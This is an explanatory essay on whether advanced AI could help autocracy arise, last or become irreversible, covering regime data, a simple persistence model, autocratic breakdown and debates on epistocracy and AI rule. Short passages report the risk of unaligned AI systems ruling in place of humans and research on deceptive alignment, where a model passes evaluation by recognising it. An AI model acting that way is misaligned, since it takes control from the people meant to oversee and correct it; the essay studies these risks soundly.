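# Advanced AI and the persistence of non-democratic government

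## What counts as non-democratic government, and what does it mean for it to persist?

Non-democratic government is any form of rule in which citizens cannot remove their leaders through fair elections. Familiar examples include absolute monarchies, military juntas and one-party states. The category also includes mostly theoretical arrangements, such as rule by people who pass an examination in politics, or by a computer system with better judgment than any of those people. Philosophers have argued over rule by the wise since Plato proposed philosopher kings, and political scientists count regimes and study how they fall. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the newer question of whether highly capable systems could make non-democratic government more likely to appear, help it last, or make it close to permanent. Some writers think they could, while others expect AI to weaken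 autocrats or make democracies work better.

Autocracy is the general word for non-democratic government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's population living in the autocracies. The figures come from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on over 4,200 scholars and country experts.

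### Who decides, and who can remove them

Classifying forms of government by who makes decisions, and by who can remove the people or machines that make them, is more useful than classifying them by name.

| Form of government | Who decides | Who can remove the deciders |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Leaders whom voters choose, directly or indirectly | Nearly all adults, in elections that the incumbents can lose |
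| Competitive authoritarianism | Incumbents who hold real elections and abuse the state to win them | Voters, in an unfair contest |
| Closed autocracy | A ruler, party or junta that faces no multiparty election | Insiders, rebels or foreign armies |
| Epistocracy | People to whom the law gives power for their knowledge or competence | The qualified few, another unelected body, or nobody |
| AI epistocracy | An AI system, because it is more likely to be right than any humans, singly or together | Whoever can still overrule it |
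| Technocracy | Technical experts | Whoever appointed them, but not the voters |
| Algocracy | Algorithms, or officials whose choices algorithms structure | Whoever controls the software |
| Futarchy | Voters on aims, betting markets on policies | Voters can change the aims, but nobody can vote out the market |

*Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2010) starts its definition of democracy from four conditions on which scholars have converged: free, fair and competitive elections; full adult suffrage; broad protection of civil liberties; and the absence of unelected authorities, such as an army or a clergy, that limit what elected officials can do. It adds a fifth, a reasonably level playing field, because some effective abuses violate no civil liberty. For example, a ruling party that controls a newspaper through a friendly owner does not plainly attack press freedom, as it would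 by closing the paper, but it still puts the opposition at a disadvantage.

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way call a regime competitive authoritarian when the opposition can campaign openly and sometimes win, but the incumbents' abuse of the state puts it at a serious disadvantage. They describe competition in these regimes as "real but unfair". Because every incumbent has some advantage, they consider the playing field uneven only when incumbents widely abuse state institutions for partisan ends, the state systematically favours them, and the opposition's ability to organise and compete suffers seriously as a result.

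Closed autocracies, such as China, hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Other regimes, such as Egypt after the Cold War, hold multiparty elections whose outcome nobody doubts. V-Dem groups these with autocracies whose elections are competitive and calls both "electoral autocracies". Nord and colleagues counted 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies in 2025.

Hungary shows why the word "fair" matters in defining non-democratic government. V-Dem coded the country as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025. On 12 April 2026, Hungarian voters ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power and gave Péter Magyar's Tisza party nearly 70% of the seats in parliament, according to Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that record turnout overwhelmed the measures Orbán had used to tilt the contest. Hungarians were able to remove a government that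 V-Dem classed as autocratic through an election, even one that favoured the incumbent, whereas voters in a closed autocracy cannot.

Other forms of non-democratic government are justified by the claim that the rulers know better. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, calls a polity epistocratic to the extent that it makes knowledge and competence legal requirements for holding political power. The law might restrict the vote to people who pass a test, or give some citizens extra votes. Brennan later proposed an "epistocratic council" whose members would have to pass a rigorous exam and could veto legislation. Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, argues that such schemes can depart from democracy in two ways: citizens have no equal say in selecting the rulers, and the rulers do not answer to the whole population afterwards. The council is harder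 to classify because every citizen could vote on which competencies the exam should cover and anyone could sit it, but the public could not dismiss members for a bad decision.

*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the overview of a handbook, describes technocracy as decision making led by experts. Technocracy requires no exam or special law, and it is undemocratic to the degree that those experts are outside voters' control.

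"Algocracy" refers to how decisions are made. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) uses this and related terms for algorithms that increasingly influence or control political and social systems, up to the point of replacing human judgement. A democracy and a dictatorship could both run a benefits office this way, so the label alone is little help in deciding whether a government is democratic. It matters more who owns the software and whether anyone outside can inspect it.

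AI epistocracy gives authority to an AI system on the grounds that it has superior knowledge. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that legitimate authority depends on conditional authorisation among relative equals. People who defer to a wise minister can still judge the minister and withdraw their consent. But nobody seems qualified to resist the judgement of a system that is supposedly far more intelligent than humans, so the authorisation becomes unconditional. On this view, people could keep the legal right to remove the system but be unable to exercise it in practice.

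Futarchy, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed, is harder to classify. Voters choose a measure of welfare, and the government adopts the policies that bettors expect to raise it. Citizens therefore control the government's goals but not its policies, so whether futarchy counts as democratic depends on how much of politics one takes to be a dispute about goals.

### Where the borders blur

No existing democracy is pure by these tests. All of them bar children from voting because they consider children incompetent, which leads Brennan to call every democracy "weakly epistocratic". They also leave large decisions to central banks, courts and independent committees. Vandamme treats unelected bodies that answer to elected ones as borderline cases. Someone could call a central bank or the European Commission democratic because its authority derives from an elected body, or call it an epistocratic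 institution inside a democracy.

To judge whether a government is democratic, it helps more to ask whether voters can take a power back than whether experts exercise it. A parliament that can rewrite its central bank's mandate by an ordinary vote can reclaim the power it delegated. If the mandate is set by a treaty that no single parliament can amend, voters have much less control over it, even though the same economists do the same work.

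Measurement also makes the line between democracy and autocracy uncertain. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) set out the scheme that sorts V-Dem's countries into types. A country counts as a democracy if it scores above 2 on two scales from 0 to 4, one for multiparty elections and one for free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. Close to a threshold, a small change in the experts' scores can turn a democracy into an autocracy. Nord and colleagues put 21 countries in this grey zone, so the true number of democracies in 2025 could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Lührmann and colleagues also found that their scheme disagreed with older datasets on 7% to 12% of country-years. If AI shifted the world's balance of regimes by only a handful of countries, the change would be hard to distinguish from this uncertainty.

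### Arising, lasting and becoming irreversible

Warnings about AI and autocracy often conflate three claims: that AI makes non-democratic government more likely to arise, that it makes such government last longer, and that it makes the change nearly irreversible. Evidence for one claim may not support the others, and may even count against them. For example, a tool that helps one conspirator seize power may help the next just as much, which would make autocracy more common but each autocrat less secure.

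Persistence, meaning how long a form of government lasts once it exists, also differs from how long a ruler stays in power. Levitsky and Way note that autocratic governments fell in Georgia, Madagascar and Zambia but new authoritarians replaced them, so non-democratic rule continued. Rulers can deliberately prolong it through entrenchment, which means making it harder to remove them or repeal their rules.

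Political scientists already distinguish between wealth's effect on whether a regime arises and its effect on whether the regime lasts. Przeworski, Alvarez, Cheibub and Limongi claimed in 2000 that transitions to democracy are unpredictable but that prosperity helps democracies survive. Epstein, Bates and colleagues retested this with more data and three regime types instead of two. They found that prosperity predicted both the exit from autocracy and the survival of full democracy, while partial democracies were the most volatile type and the hardest to predict.

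### A two-state model

A little arithmetic keeps the claims apart. Suppose every country is either a democracy or a non-democracy. Each year a democracy falls with probability *a*, and a non-democracy democratises with probability *b*. If *x* is the non-democratic share this year, next year's expected share is

*x*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *x*)*a*.

The share settles when exits balance entries, that is, when *bx* = *a*(1 − *x*), which gives

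*x* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A non-democracy has the same chance *b* of ending each year, so it lasts 1/*b* years on average, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a particular number on a die.

| Case | *a* | *b* | Long-run non-democratic share | Average non-democratic spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 3% | 25% | 33 years |
| Democracies fall more often | 10% | 3% | 77% | 33 years |
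| Non-democracies last longer | 1% | 0.3% | 77% | 333 years |
| Permanence | 1% | 0 | 100% | Without end |

The rates are illustrative. The real non-democratic share at the end of 2025 was 51% of countries, about double the starting case.

Raising *a* tenfold and cutting *b* tenfold lead to the same long-run share of non-democracies, but for different reasons. With the higher *a*, democracies last only ten years on average, and non-democracies are common because new ones keep appearing. With the lower *b*, democracies still last 100 years on average, but a country that loses its democracy takes an average of 333 years to regain it. About 74% of non-democracies would then reach their hundredth year, compared with 5% in the starting case. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring how often non-democracies end, not just counting regimes in a single year.

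The non-democratic share of governments also changes slowly. If *b*, the yearly rate at which non-democracies become democracies, dropped overnight from 3% to 0.3%, the share would take about 53 years to rise halfway from 25% to its new long-run level of 77%. AI could therefore make autocracies far more durable, and the totals in the yearly surveys might still look unremarkable for decades.

Countries can keep moving into and out of democracy even when the share of democracies is steady. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) illustrates this with a similar model that adds a mixed regime between democracy and autocracy. Its illustrative rates imply that, in the long run, 50% of countries are democracies, 29% are autocracies and 21% are mixed regimes. At that point, 5% of all countries still leave democracy every year, and another 5% enter it.

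The two-state model ignores that rates differ between countries and may change as a regime ages, and that one regime's fall can affect neighbouring countries. The differences between countries matter most for persistence. If most autocracies were fragile and a few had a *b* near zero, the average *b* might look ordinary for a long time while the durable ones accumulated.

### What lock-in means

The model's limiting case, at *b* = 0, is permanence. Writers on the long-term future use a broader term, lock-in, but disagree about its meaning. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from the research organisation Forethought, defines it as an event before which there is notable uncertainty about how some important feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and after which far fewer outcomes are likely. These probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has seen the histories of millions of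 similar civilisations, so an outcome does not count as uncertain just because people cannot predict it. Human extinction is one example of lock-in. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord instead used the term for cases where key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

Ord's test is about the ability to make changes, so it has to specify whose ability counts. For example, AI officials might have full power to amend the constitution but be designed never to want to. Whether change is then almost impossible depends on whether an ability that nobody will use counts. Forethought prefers its own definition, which is based on prediction, because the prediction is the same either way. It concedes that this definition cannot distinguish a rash decision to freeze someone's current ideas from a thoughtful society that stays open to changing its mind but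 probably won't. This is a considerable drawback when the definition is applied to government, because a people that freely re-elects democratic parties for ever would count as locked in, just like a people that cannot get rid of a tyrant. Forethought's definition suits forecasts of how long a regime will last, while Ord's is closer to what most people fear.

In the two-state model, no lock-in occurs while *a* and *b* both exceed zero. A spell of 333 years is long by human standards, but the long-run mix of regimes is the same wherever the world starts. If *b* falls to exactly zero while *a* stays positive, every country will eventually become non-democratic, even if three in four are still democracies when *b* reaches zero. If *a* is zero and *b* is positive, every country will eventually become a democracy. Forethought makes the general point that a society with a fixed yearly chance of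 entering a stable state will, given enough time, enter one. Its discussion of the lock-in of values concerns periods far longer than 333 years, lasting at least millions of years.

### AGI and alignment

Forethought's argument that such stability could become feasible assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It also depends on alignment, which means getting an AI system to reliably pursue its intended goals. Rulers need alignment as much as anyone else, because a police force of machines with other goals is no safer for them than a disloyal human one. Forethought warns that if AI systems become more capable and numerous without alignment, they could end up ruling in place of any humans.

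The AI of October 2026 falls short of AGI in this sense. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks by OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention. Progress has still been fast. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

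## How long have non-democratic governments lasted, and what ended them?

The median autocracy since the Second World War lasted 14 years, according to *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014). The paper dates the start and end of 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group the leaders come from. By this definition, Egypt's regime continued after Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat, because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle. In Iran, one autocratic regime ended and another began when clerics replaced the shah in 1979.

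Rulers, regimes and non-democratic government as a whole last for different lengths of time. Autocrats lasted about seven years on average before being ousted. Unbroken runs of autocracy, which end only when a country democratises, had a median length of 23 years in one widely used dataset and 28 in another. These runs last longer than individual regimes because more than half of the regimes that collapsed were followed by another autocracy.

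The two-state model counts only democratisation as an exit, so *b* can be estimated from the length of these runs. If the yearly rate is constant, a median of 23 years implies a *b* of about 3%, the same as in the model's starting case, and a median of 28 years implies about 2.5%. To make non-democratic government more persistent, AI would have to lower this rate below its historical level.

### Parties, juntas and strongmen

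Some types of autocracy last much longer than others. Geddes and colleagues call a regime personalist when one person controls policy and appointments, dominant-party when a ruling party controls them, and military when officers rule together and can restrain the dictator.

| Type of regime | Median life | Collapses that involved force | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist | 8 years | More than 80% | Democracy in about half of cases, 1990–2010 |
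| Military | 8 years | Fewer than half | Democracy more often than after any other type |
| Dominant-party | Close to 23 years | More than 60% | Democracy in about two-thirds of cases, 1990–2010 |
| Monarchy | Close to 23 years | Most | Democracy in one country of eight since 1945 |

The medians combine military regimes with personalist ones, and dominant-party regimes with monarchies. Yearly failure rates distinguish these types better. About 2% of monarchies fell in an average year, compared with about 13% of military regimes.

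These differences may arise partly from what happens to rulers after they leave power. A junta can hand over the government and go back to running the army. Personalist rulers have more to fear, since 69% of them were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing power, compared with 37% of the leaders of dominant-party regimes. Democratisation improves a personalist ruler's chances of avoiding all three, but only from 16% to 36%. Geddes and colleagues suggest that this is why personalist rulers seldom negotiate their departure.

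Fewer than one in five forced collapses led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of unforced ones. However, the comparison does not control for other differences between countries, and the conditions that make a collapse violent might also make democracy unlikely.

### Who removes autocrats

Autocrats who lose power against their will usually lose it to insiders in their own regime. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examined 316 leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or a constitutional process, such as an election or hereditary succession. Of the 303 whose exit he could explain, regime insiders removed 205 (68%) and popular uprisings removed 32. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

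Coups are the main danger to a dictator but a much weaker threat to the regime. Svolik counts any forced removal by insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. His 205 cases include Leonid Brezhnev's removal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, after which the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another 27 years. Geddes and colleagues found more generally that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies brought a change of regime, and fewer than a quarter brought democracy.

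Coups have also become less common. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* links this partly to the end of the Cold War and partly to the decline of military regimes, in which coups work almost like votes of no confidence. These regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, but less than 10% by the time the essay appeared.

### How regimes come apart

Non-democratic governments tend to collapse from several causes at once. In Romania, Nicolae Ceauşescu's austerity programme had caused nearly a decade of severe shortages by December 1989, when riots broke out in Timişoara. He called a rally in Bucharest to condemn the riots, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned against him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was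 under arrest, and a military court soon had him shot.

Svolik uses the case to illustrate popular revolt, but it also involved defection. The crowd gave the soldiers a reason to choose sides, and their choice decided the outcome. A ruler who depends on human soldiers always runs the risk that they will defect, which is one reason some writers worry about automated forces. In Tunisia in 2011, too, soldiers and civilian officials who had supported Zine El Abidine Ben Ali worked together to move the country towards democracy after protests drove him out. Similar protests against the shah of Iran ended in clerical rule, so mass revolt can bring down a regime without determining what replaces it.

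Economic failure has a similar limitation. *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999) found strong evidence that regime changes of all kinds are more likely in downturns. Przeworski and his co-authors had concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues reply that those data counted a collapse only if democracy followed, so the result shows only that crises do not make democratisation more likely. They expect fast growth to prolong particular regimes but not a country's whole run of autocracy. If they are right, an AI-driven boom could help incumbent rulers without changing *b* much.

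Foreign armies remove few autocrats, though they did remove Saddam Hussein. One country's example can affect many others at once. Of the 16 communist countries of 1988, five soon ceased to exist, one fell to warlords, five democratised, and five kept their old regimes. The Arab Spring led to less change. By 2014, four regimes had fallen and only Tunisia had democratised. Tunisia is no longer a democracy, and at the end of 2025 Nord and colleagues counted Israel as the only one in the Middle East and North Africa.

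Rulers also lose power by holding votes they expect to win. Augusto Pinochet lost a 1988 plebiscite in Chile on whether he should stay in office. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos called an early presidential election for February 1986 and claimed victory amid widespread reports of fraud. His defence minister and a senior general then defected, crowds shielded them from loyal troops, and Marcos fled. Orbán conceded after his defeat in 2026, so no mutiny was necessary to remove him. Each ruler had overestimated his support, a mistake that better information might have prevented.

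### Waiting for the dictator to die

Some rulers stay in power until they die. The economist Bryan Caplan considers such deaths the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. In extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" on Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2018), Caplan has also estimated an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had become immortal, as he hoped to.

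Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford, disagreed on the same podcast. He used databases of political leaders to estimate how age changes a ruler's chance of losing power, then modelled a world in which rulers did not age. The average authoritarian ruler in that world stayed in power only about four years beyond the usual 12 or so. New dictators face a high risk of removal, which falls as they eliminate their rivals and later slowly rises again, partly because of age. Most lose power before that later rise, and, as in Svolik's data, the people around them are a greater danger than ageing.

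Caplan's 80% chance that Stalin would have stayed in power from 1953 to 2018 looks too high against the historical record. It implies a yearly risk of removal of about 0.3%. Monarchs are the safest autocrats in the data that Geddes and colleagues used, but even they had a yearly risk of about 5%, excluding natural deaths. At that rate, a ruler would have about a 4% chance of lasting 65 years.

But Sandberg's average could include some very long reigns, which matter more than the average to anyone worried about lock-in. If only one dictator in ten benefited from not ageing, a mean gain of four years would give each of those few an extra 40. Svolik's theory gives a reason to expect such a minority, because it separates rulers whose allies can still threaten to replace them from "established autocrats" who have escaped that threat. Among the exceptional rulers, Stalin held power until his fatal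 stroke, and Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for half a century before retiring.

Dictators are also getting older. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, found that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders' average has stayed at about 55. The explanations he examines include longer lives and better strategies for keeping power. Ageing probably accounts for more of the risk to today's autocrats than it did for their predecessors, so ending ageing might add more than four years to their time in power.

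Even so, Caplan's examples concern what autocracies do, and both regimes outlived their leaders. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 38 years after Stalin's death, and the Chinese party still rules. In Syria, Hafez al-Asad spent his last years removing potential rivals to his son Bashar, who took over in 2000 and ruled until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. A leader's death creates an opportunity for change, but a well-prepared regime can survive it. Ending ageing would therefore do more to preserve a ruler's ideas than to stop countries from democratising.

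### The current trend, and doubts about it

V-Dem counted 36 democracies in 1975, a peak of 95 in 2016, and 87 at the end of 2025. Existing autocracies have also hardened, with the number of closed ones rising from 22 in 2019 to 35. Nord and colleagues found that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18 were becoming more democratic. These figures are compatible with the researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that democracy may be a passing phase, but a ten-year decline is weak evidence for that.

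The recent decline in democracy looks worse when measured by people than by countries. On V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, the average country's score has fallen 10% from its 2012 peak, while the population-weighted average has fallen 30% from its 2003 peak. Our World in Data reports that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India's 1.4 billion people, whom V-Dem no longer counts as living in a democracy, equal about four-fifths of that fall.

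The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have questioned whether democracy has declined globally. Indices such as V-Dem's rely heavily on expert judgement, and experts may have become more pessimistic. When Little and Meng looked at more objective indicators, such as how incumbents fare in elections, they found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They acknowledged that leaders may now be undermining democracy in subtler ways that such indicators miss.

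Geddes and colleagues raise a different problem with an older index, Polity, which scores countries from −10 to 10. Scholars often date the end of an autocracy to the year its score crosses a threshold for democracy. This misses Idi Amin's seizure of power in Uganda in 1971, because the government he overthrew was also autocratic. Using jumps of three points or more instead would classify Iran's 1979 revolution as a move to democracy. V-Dem's yearly totals also miss cases where one autocracy replaces another, because the number of autocracies stays the same. The totals therefore cannot show whether AI is making individual regimes more secure.

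### The thinner record of rule by the knowledgeable

No dataset gives the lifespan of epistocracies, because no modern state has given supreme power to people who passed a test of knowledge. Chinese emperors selected officials by examination for about 1,300 years, until 1905, but did not have to take the exam themselves. The other precedents are small parts of larger systems, and most had purposes besides promoting good judgment.

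Britain used to give university graduates an extra vote, which they could cast for a university member of parliament as well as voting where they lived. Oxford and Cambridge had elected their own members since 1603, and other universities later gained seats. A separate rule gave many owners of business premises a second vote. A Labour government abolished both privileges in 1948. The university seats had lasted more than three centuries, but their members never had much power, and in 1945 they held only 12 of the 640 seats in the House of Commons. Once nearly every adult could vote, a party with a majority could abolish the university seats by ordinary legislation, and there were far too few graduates to stop it.

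Literacy tests in the American South were much harder to repeal from within, because they excluded the people with the most reason to vote for repeal. Southern states used them from 1890 to keep Black citizens from voting, and local officials had wide discretion over who passed. Change had to come from Congress, which suspended the tests across much of the South in 1965, extended the ban to the whole country in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975. Since the aim was racial exclusion, the tests are poor evidence about how an honest exam would work. They do show that a restricted electorate can protect the restriction for 75 years, even in a country that holds competitive elections.

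Technocratic cabinets have been far more fragile. In November 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, Italy's president appointed the economist Mario Monti to lead a government without party politicians. Monti still needed a majority in parliament, and he resigned after Silvio Berlusconi's party withdrew its support in December 2012. The alliance he then led into the election won only about a tenth of the vote. His government lasted 17 months. The parties let experts take unpopular decisions in an emergency, but they kept the power to dismiss them and used it once an election was near.

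Central banks have been more durable. The United States Federal Reserve dates from 1913, and the Bank of England has set interest rates independently since 1997. Both have a narrow task, and elected politicians can change their mandates by law. Politicians have reasons to preserve their independence, which can make a promise of low inflation more credible and gives ministers someone else to blame for high interest rates. A treaty also protects the European Central Bank's mandate.

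These few cases suggest that expert rule can last either by keeping the support of elected politicians or by denying the vote to the people it harms. Central banks have kept politicians' support, so the fact that they have lasted does not imply that voters have lost control. The literacy tests lasted because the people they harmed could not vote to end them, and a full epistocracy would be protected in the same way from anyone who failed its exam. Monti's cabinet lost the support of elected politicians and could not govern without it.

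## Does more capable AI strengthen the case for rule by those who know best?

More capable AI would strengthen the claim that somebody knows best, but it would do much less to show that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule. Experts who governed in the past were, at best, somewhat better informed than the people they ruled, while an AI system might one day choose far better policies than any human could. Whether citizens would accept such a ruler matters for the persistence of non-democratic government, because few people try to overthrow a government they consider both competent and rightful.

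### A right to competent government

Jason Brennan's argument for epistocracy starts with juries. Suppose a jury convicts a defendant while ignoring the evidence, or for being a Muslim. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan holds that the defendant has no duty to accept such a verdict and that the state acts unjustly if it knowingly enforces it, even if the verdict is correct. From this he derives a "competence principle", which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through decisions that are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or that are made by people who are.

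Governments constantly make decisions of this kind, and voters choose who governs. A majority that votes at random, or out of racism, exposes everyone else to serious risk, including children and foreign residents who have no vote. Brennan therefore regards the vote as a small share of power over other people that needs justifying, as a juror's power does.

Brennan's 2011 article defends restricted suffrage, under which citizens would have to pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates in order to vote. Under John Stuart Mill's earlier proposal for plural voting, everyone could vote, but the better educated would get extra votes. Brennan's epistocratic council would leave elections unchanged and have only a veto. The schemes differ in how easily the public could undo them. Restricted suffrage, like the literacy tests in the American South, takes the vote from the people most likely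 to want repeal. A council could veto its own abolition unless the constitution exempted that decision from its veto.

Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that a voting exam would be unjust, because reasonable people disagree about where competence begins, but he thinks it no worse than a minimum voting age, which is also a rough cutoff. He expects parties and interest groups to try to capture the exam, and he admits that nobody knows how well it would work. He suggests trying it first in one relatively uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire.

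The competence principle sets a minimum standard, which limits its support for rule by AI. A jury that listens carefully and reasons fairly meets the standard even if a computer would have reached the right verdict more often. But Brennan also argues that decision-makers must not expose others to undue risk, and what counts as undue may depend on the alternatives. A doctor who ignores a much better diagnostic test may be negligent, even if her unaided judgement was acceptable before the test existed. Ignoring reliable AI advice could likewise become a form of incompetence. That would oblige officials to consult the AI system without giving it a right to overrule them.

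### From knowledge to authority

The philosopher David Estlund, Brennan's main opponent, breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims in his book *Democratic Authority*: some political questions have correct answers, some citizens know more of those answers than others, and their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a nutritionist may know exactly what someone should eat but still have no right to impose a diet on them.

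AI progress could make it almost undeniable that somebody, or something, knows more than others, but it would not show that knowing more gives anyone the right to rule. Brennan replies that he does not need to show this, because he argues only that ignorance disqualifies people from power. His reply works fairly well for a voting exam, which leaves power with people who already had a vote, but less well for an AI ruler. Even if no human were competent to govern, anyone who wanted to put a machine in charge would still need a positive reason for people to obey it.

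In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) argues that people in a democracy are still subject to the power of others, but that this subjection is distinctively symmetrical. Nobody has legal power over another person that the other lacks in return. He compares a right to this symmetry with the right against paternalism. Adults may generally make their own mistakes, but parents may overrule a small child because the child is not competent and the parent can prevent serious errors. If this "competence gap" can justify overruling a child, it might also justify overruling an electorate. Estlund does not conclude that it does, but he thinks defenders of democracy have to answer the argument.

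A highly capable AI system could make this gap enormous. But Estlund adds that the size of the gap is probably not enough to justify rule by the more competent. Nobody may take over a capable adult's decisions merely because they would make better ones. If voters are above some threshold of competence, it may not matter how far the AI exceeds that threshold. The argument for AI rule then depends on how badly people govern themselves, which progress in AI does not settle. AI progress could still raise the threshold indirectly, if new technology made political mistakes much more harmful.

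An AI ruler would also change who is subject to whom. Under a voting exam, a citizen who passes gains power over a neighbour who fails. If a machine made all the laws, neither neighbour would have legal power over the other, but both would be subject to a system they could not control. Anyone able to retrain that system would have power over them both, so rule by AI could in practice be rule by the people who control it. *The Rise of the Sophocrats* (Calloni, 2026) uses the word "sophocracy" for an emerging form of rule based on control of the infrastructure of knowledge.

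### The demographic objection

Estlund's best-known argument against epistocracy starts from the principle that nobody may have power over others without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Someone could reasonably suspect that educated people share biases that cancel out the benefits of their education. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, illustrates the idea with a presidential candidate who understands international finance. The knowledge is useful, but a voter might suspect that people who acquire it on Wall Street tend to care less about social justice. On Estlund's view, a reasonable suspicion of this kind is enough to defeat the case for giving the educated more power, so he does not need to show that they would govern badly.

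Gibbons (2025), in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, separates this worry about bad decisions from the complaint that unequal power between social groups is unjust in itself. He also describes how a fair exam that selected for knowledge might select for bias too. Learning about politics takes time and brings little personal benefit, so the people who do it are often strong partisans, who tend to process political information in a biased way.

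Mulligan answers that an objection to epistocracy fails if it would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy. He thinks the demographic objection does this, because ordinary electorates are also biased. Bryan Caplan, for example, has argued that the American public underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners. Estlund tries to block this argument by saying that unequal voting permanently places some people under the rule of others, and so needs extra justification. Mulligan disagrees, arguing that the natural default is no government, not democracy. Brennan argues in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that some kinds of epistocracy escape the objection, and that the objection otherwise relies on questionable empirical assumptions.

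Mulligan seems to be right about accuracy, since a suspicion of hidden bias cannot show that either electorate is wiser. But even if the two systems tie on accuracy, democracy could still be preferable on grounds of equality.

Gibbons argues that if nobody can tell which system makes better decisions, that uncertainty is a reason to keep whichever one already exists. Neither people in a democracy nor people in an epistocracy could then justify switching on the grounds that the other system decides better. He acknowledges that democracy may be valuable in itself, but denies that this value always outweighs the risk of worse decisions. An established AI government could therefore benefit from the same presumption against change that protects democracy today.

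### An AI ruler that belongs to no social class

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI. The demographic objection shows why this is plausible. An AI system did not grow up in a wealthy family or take up politics out of party loyalty. Rule by AI would not divide citizens into those who passed an exam and those who failed.

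But the objection applies more generally, because the process that produces competence may also produce a hidden defect, as training an AI system could. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites research on "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to pursue the intended goals during evaluation but pursues others once in use. A human candidate with undetected biases can also pass an honest exam, but a deceptively aligned system could pass because it recognised the exam. The expert/boss fallacy also applies to AI rulers, since a machine's knowledge gives it no more authority than a nutritionist's does.

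Donahue, who does not support AI rule, uses it to look for a flaw in epistocracy that would remain even if the ruler were almost always right. His Collective Moral Achievement Objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to its individual members, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. For example, Britain's 1833 act abolishing slavery in most of its empire followed decades of petitions, boycotts and parliamentary votes. If an AI had ordered abolition instead, the British people could not have claimed it as their achievement.

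Unlike most objections, this one does not weaken as AI improves. But in the example, an enslaved person would surely have preferred a machine that ended slavery in 1733 to a people that earned the credit for ending it a century later. Estlund raises the same difficulty for other defences of democracy, including his own, when he asks how much injustice people should tolerate to preserve the value that democracy is supposed to have. A people that gives up governing itself does lose a chance at moral achievement, but this seems too weak a reason to refuse a ruler that would reliably prevent great wrongs. Such a people could also achieve something outside lawmaking, for instance by taking in refugees or giving generously to the poor abroad.

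The objection is stronger when it includes responsibility as well as credit. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* argues that even an AI system able to identify citizens' judgements could not ensure that they had formed those judgements through informed debate. On this account, democracy is a process of collective decision that involves agency and accountability. When people decide badly, they can recognise the mistake as their own and change course. They get no practice at this if they have only ever received good decisions, and they may need it if those decisions stop being good.

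### Keeping the aims and delegating the means

Henrik Skaug Sætra offered a conditional defence of an "AI technocracy" in 2020. He concluded that objections based on political participation, legitimacy, the amorality of machines, transparency and accountability do not defeat the idea, provided that people control society's fundamental goals and that mechanisms for control and backup are in place. The defence depends on those conditions, and goals are hard to separate from policies. An AI told to reduce road deaths could lower speed limits, ban motorcycles or make driving expensive. These options trade lives against money and freedom in ways the goal does not specify, so the AI would be choosing between values as well as methods.

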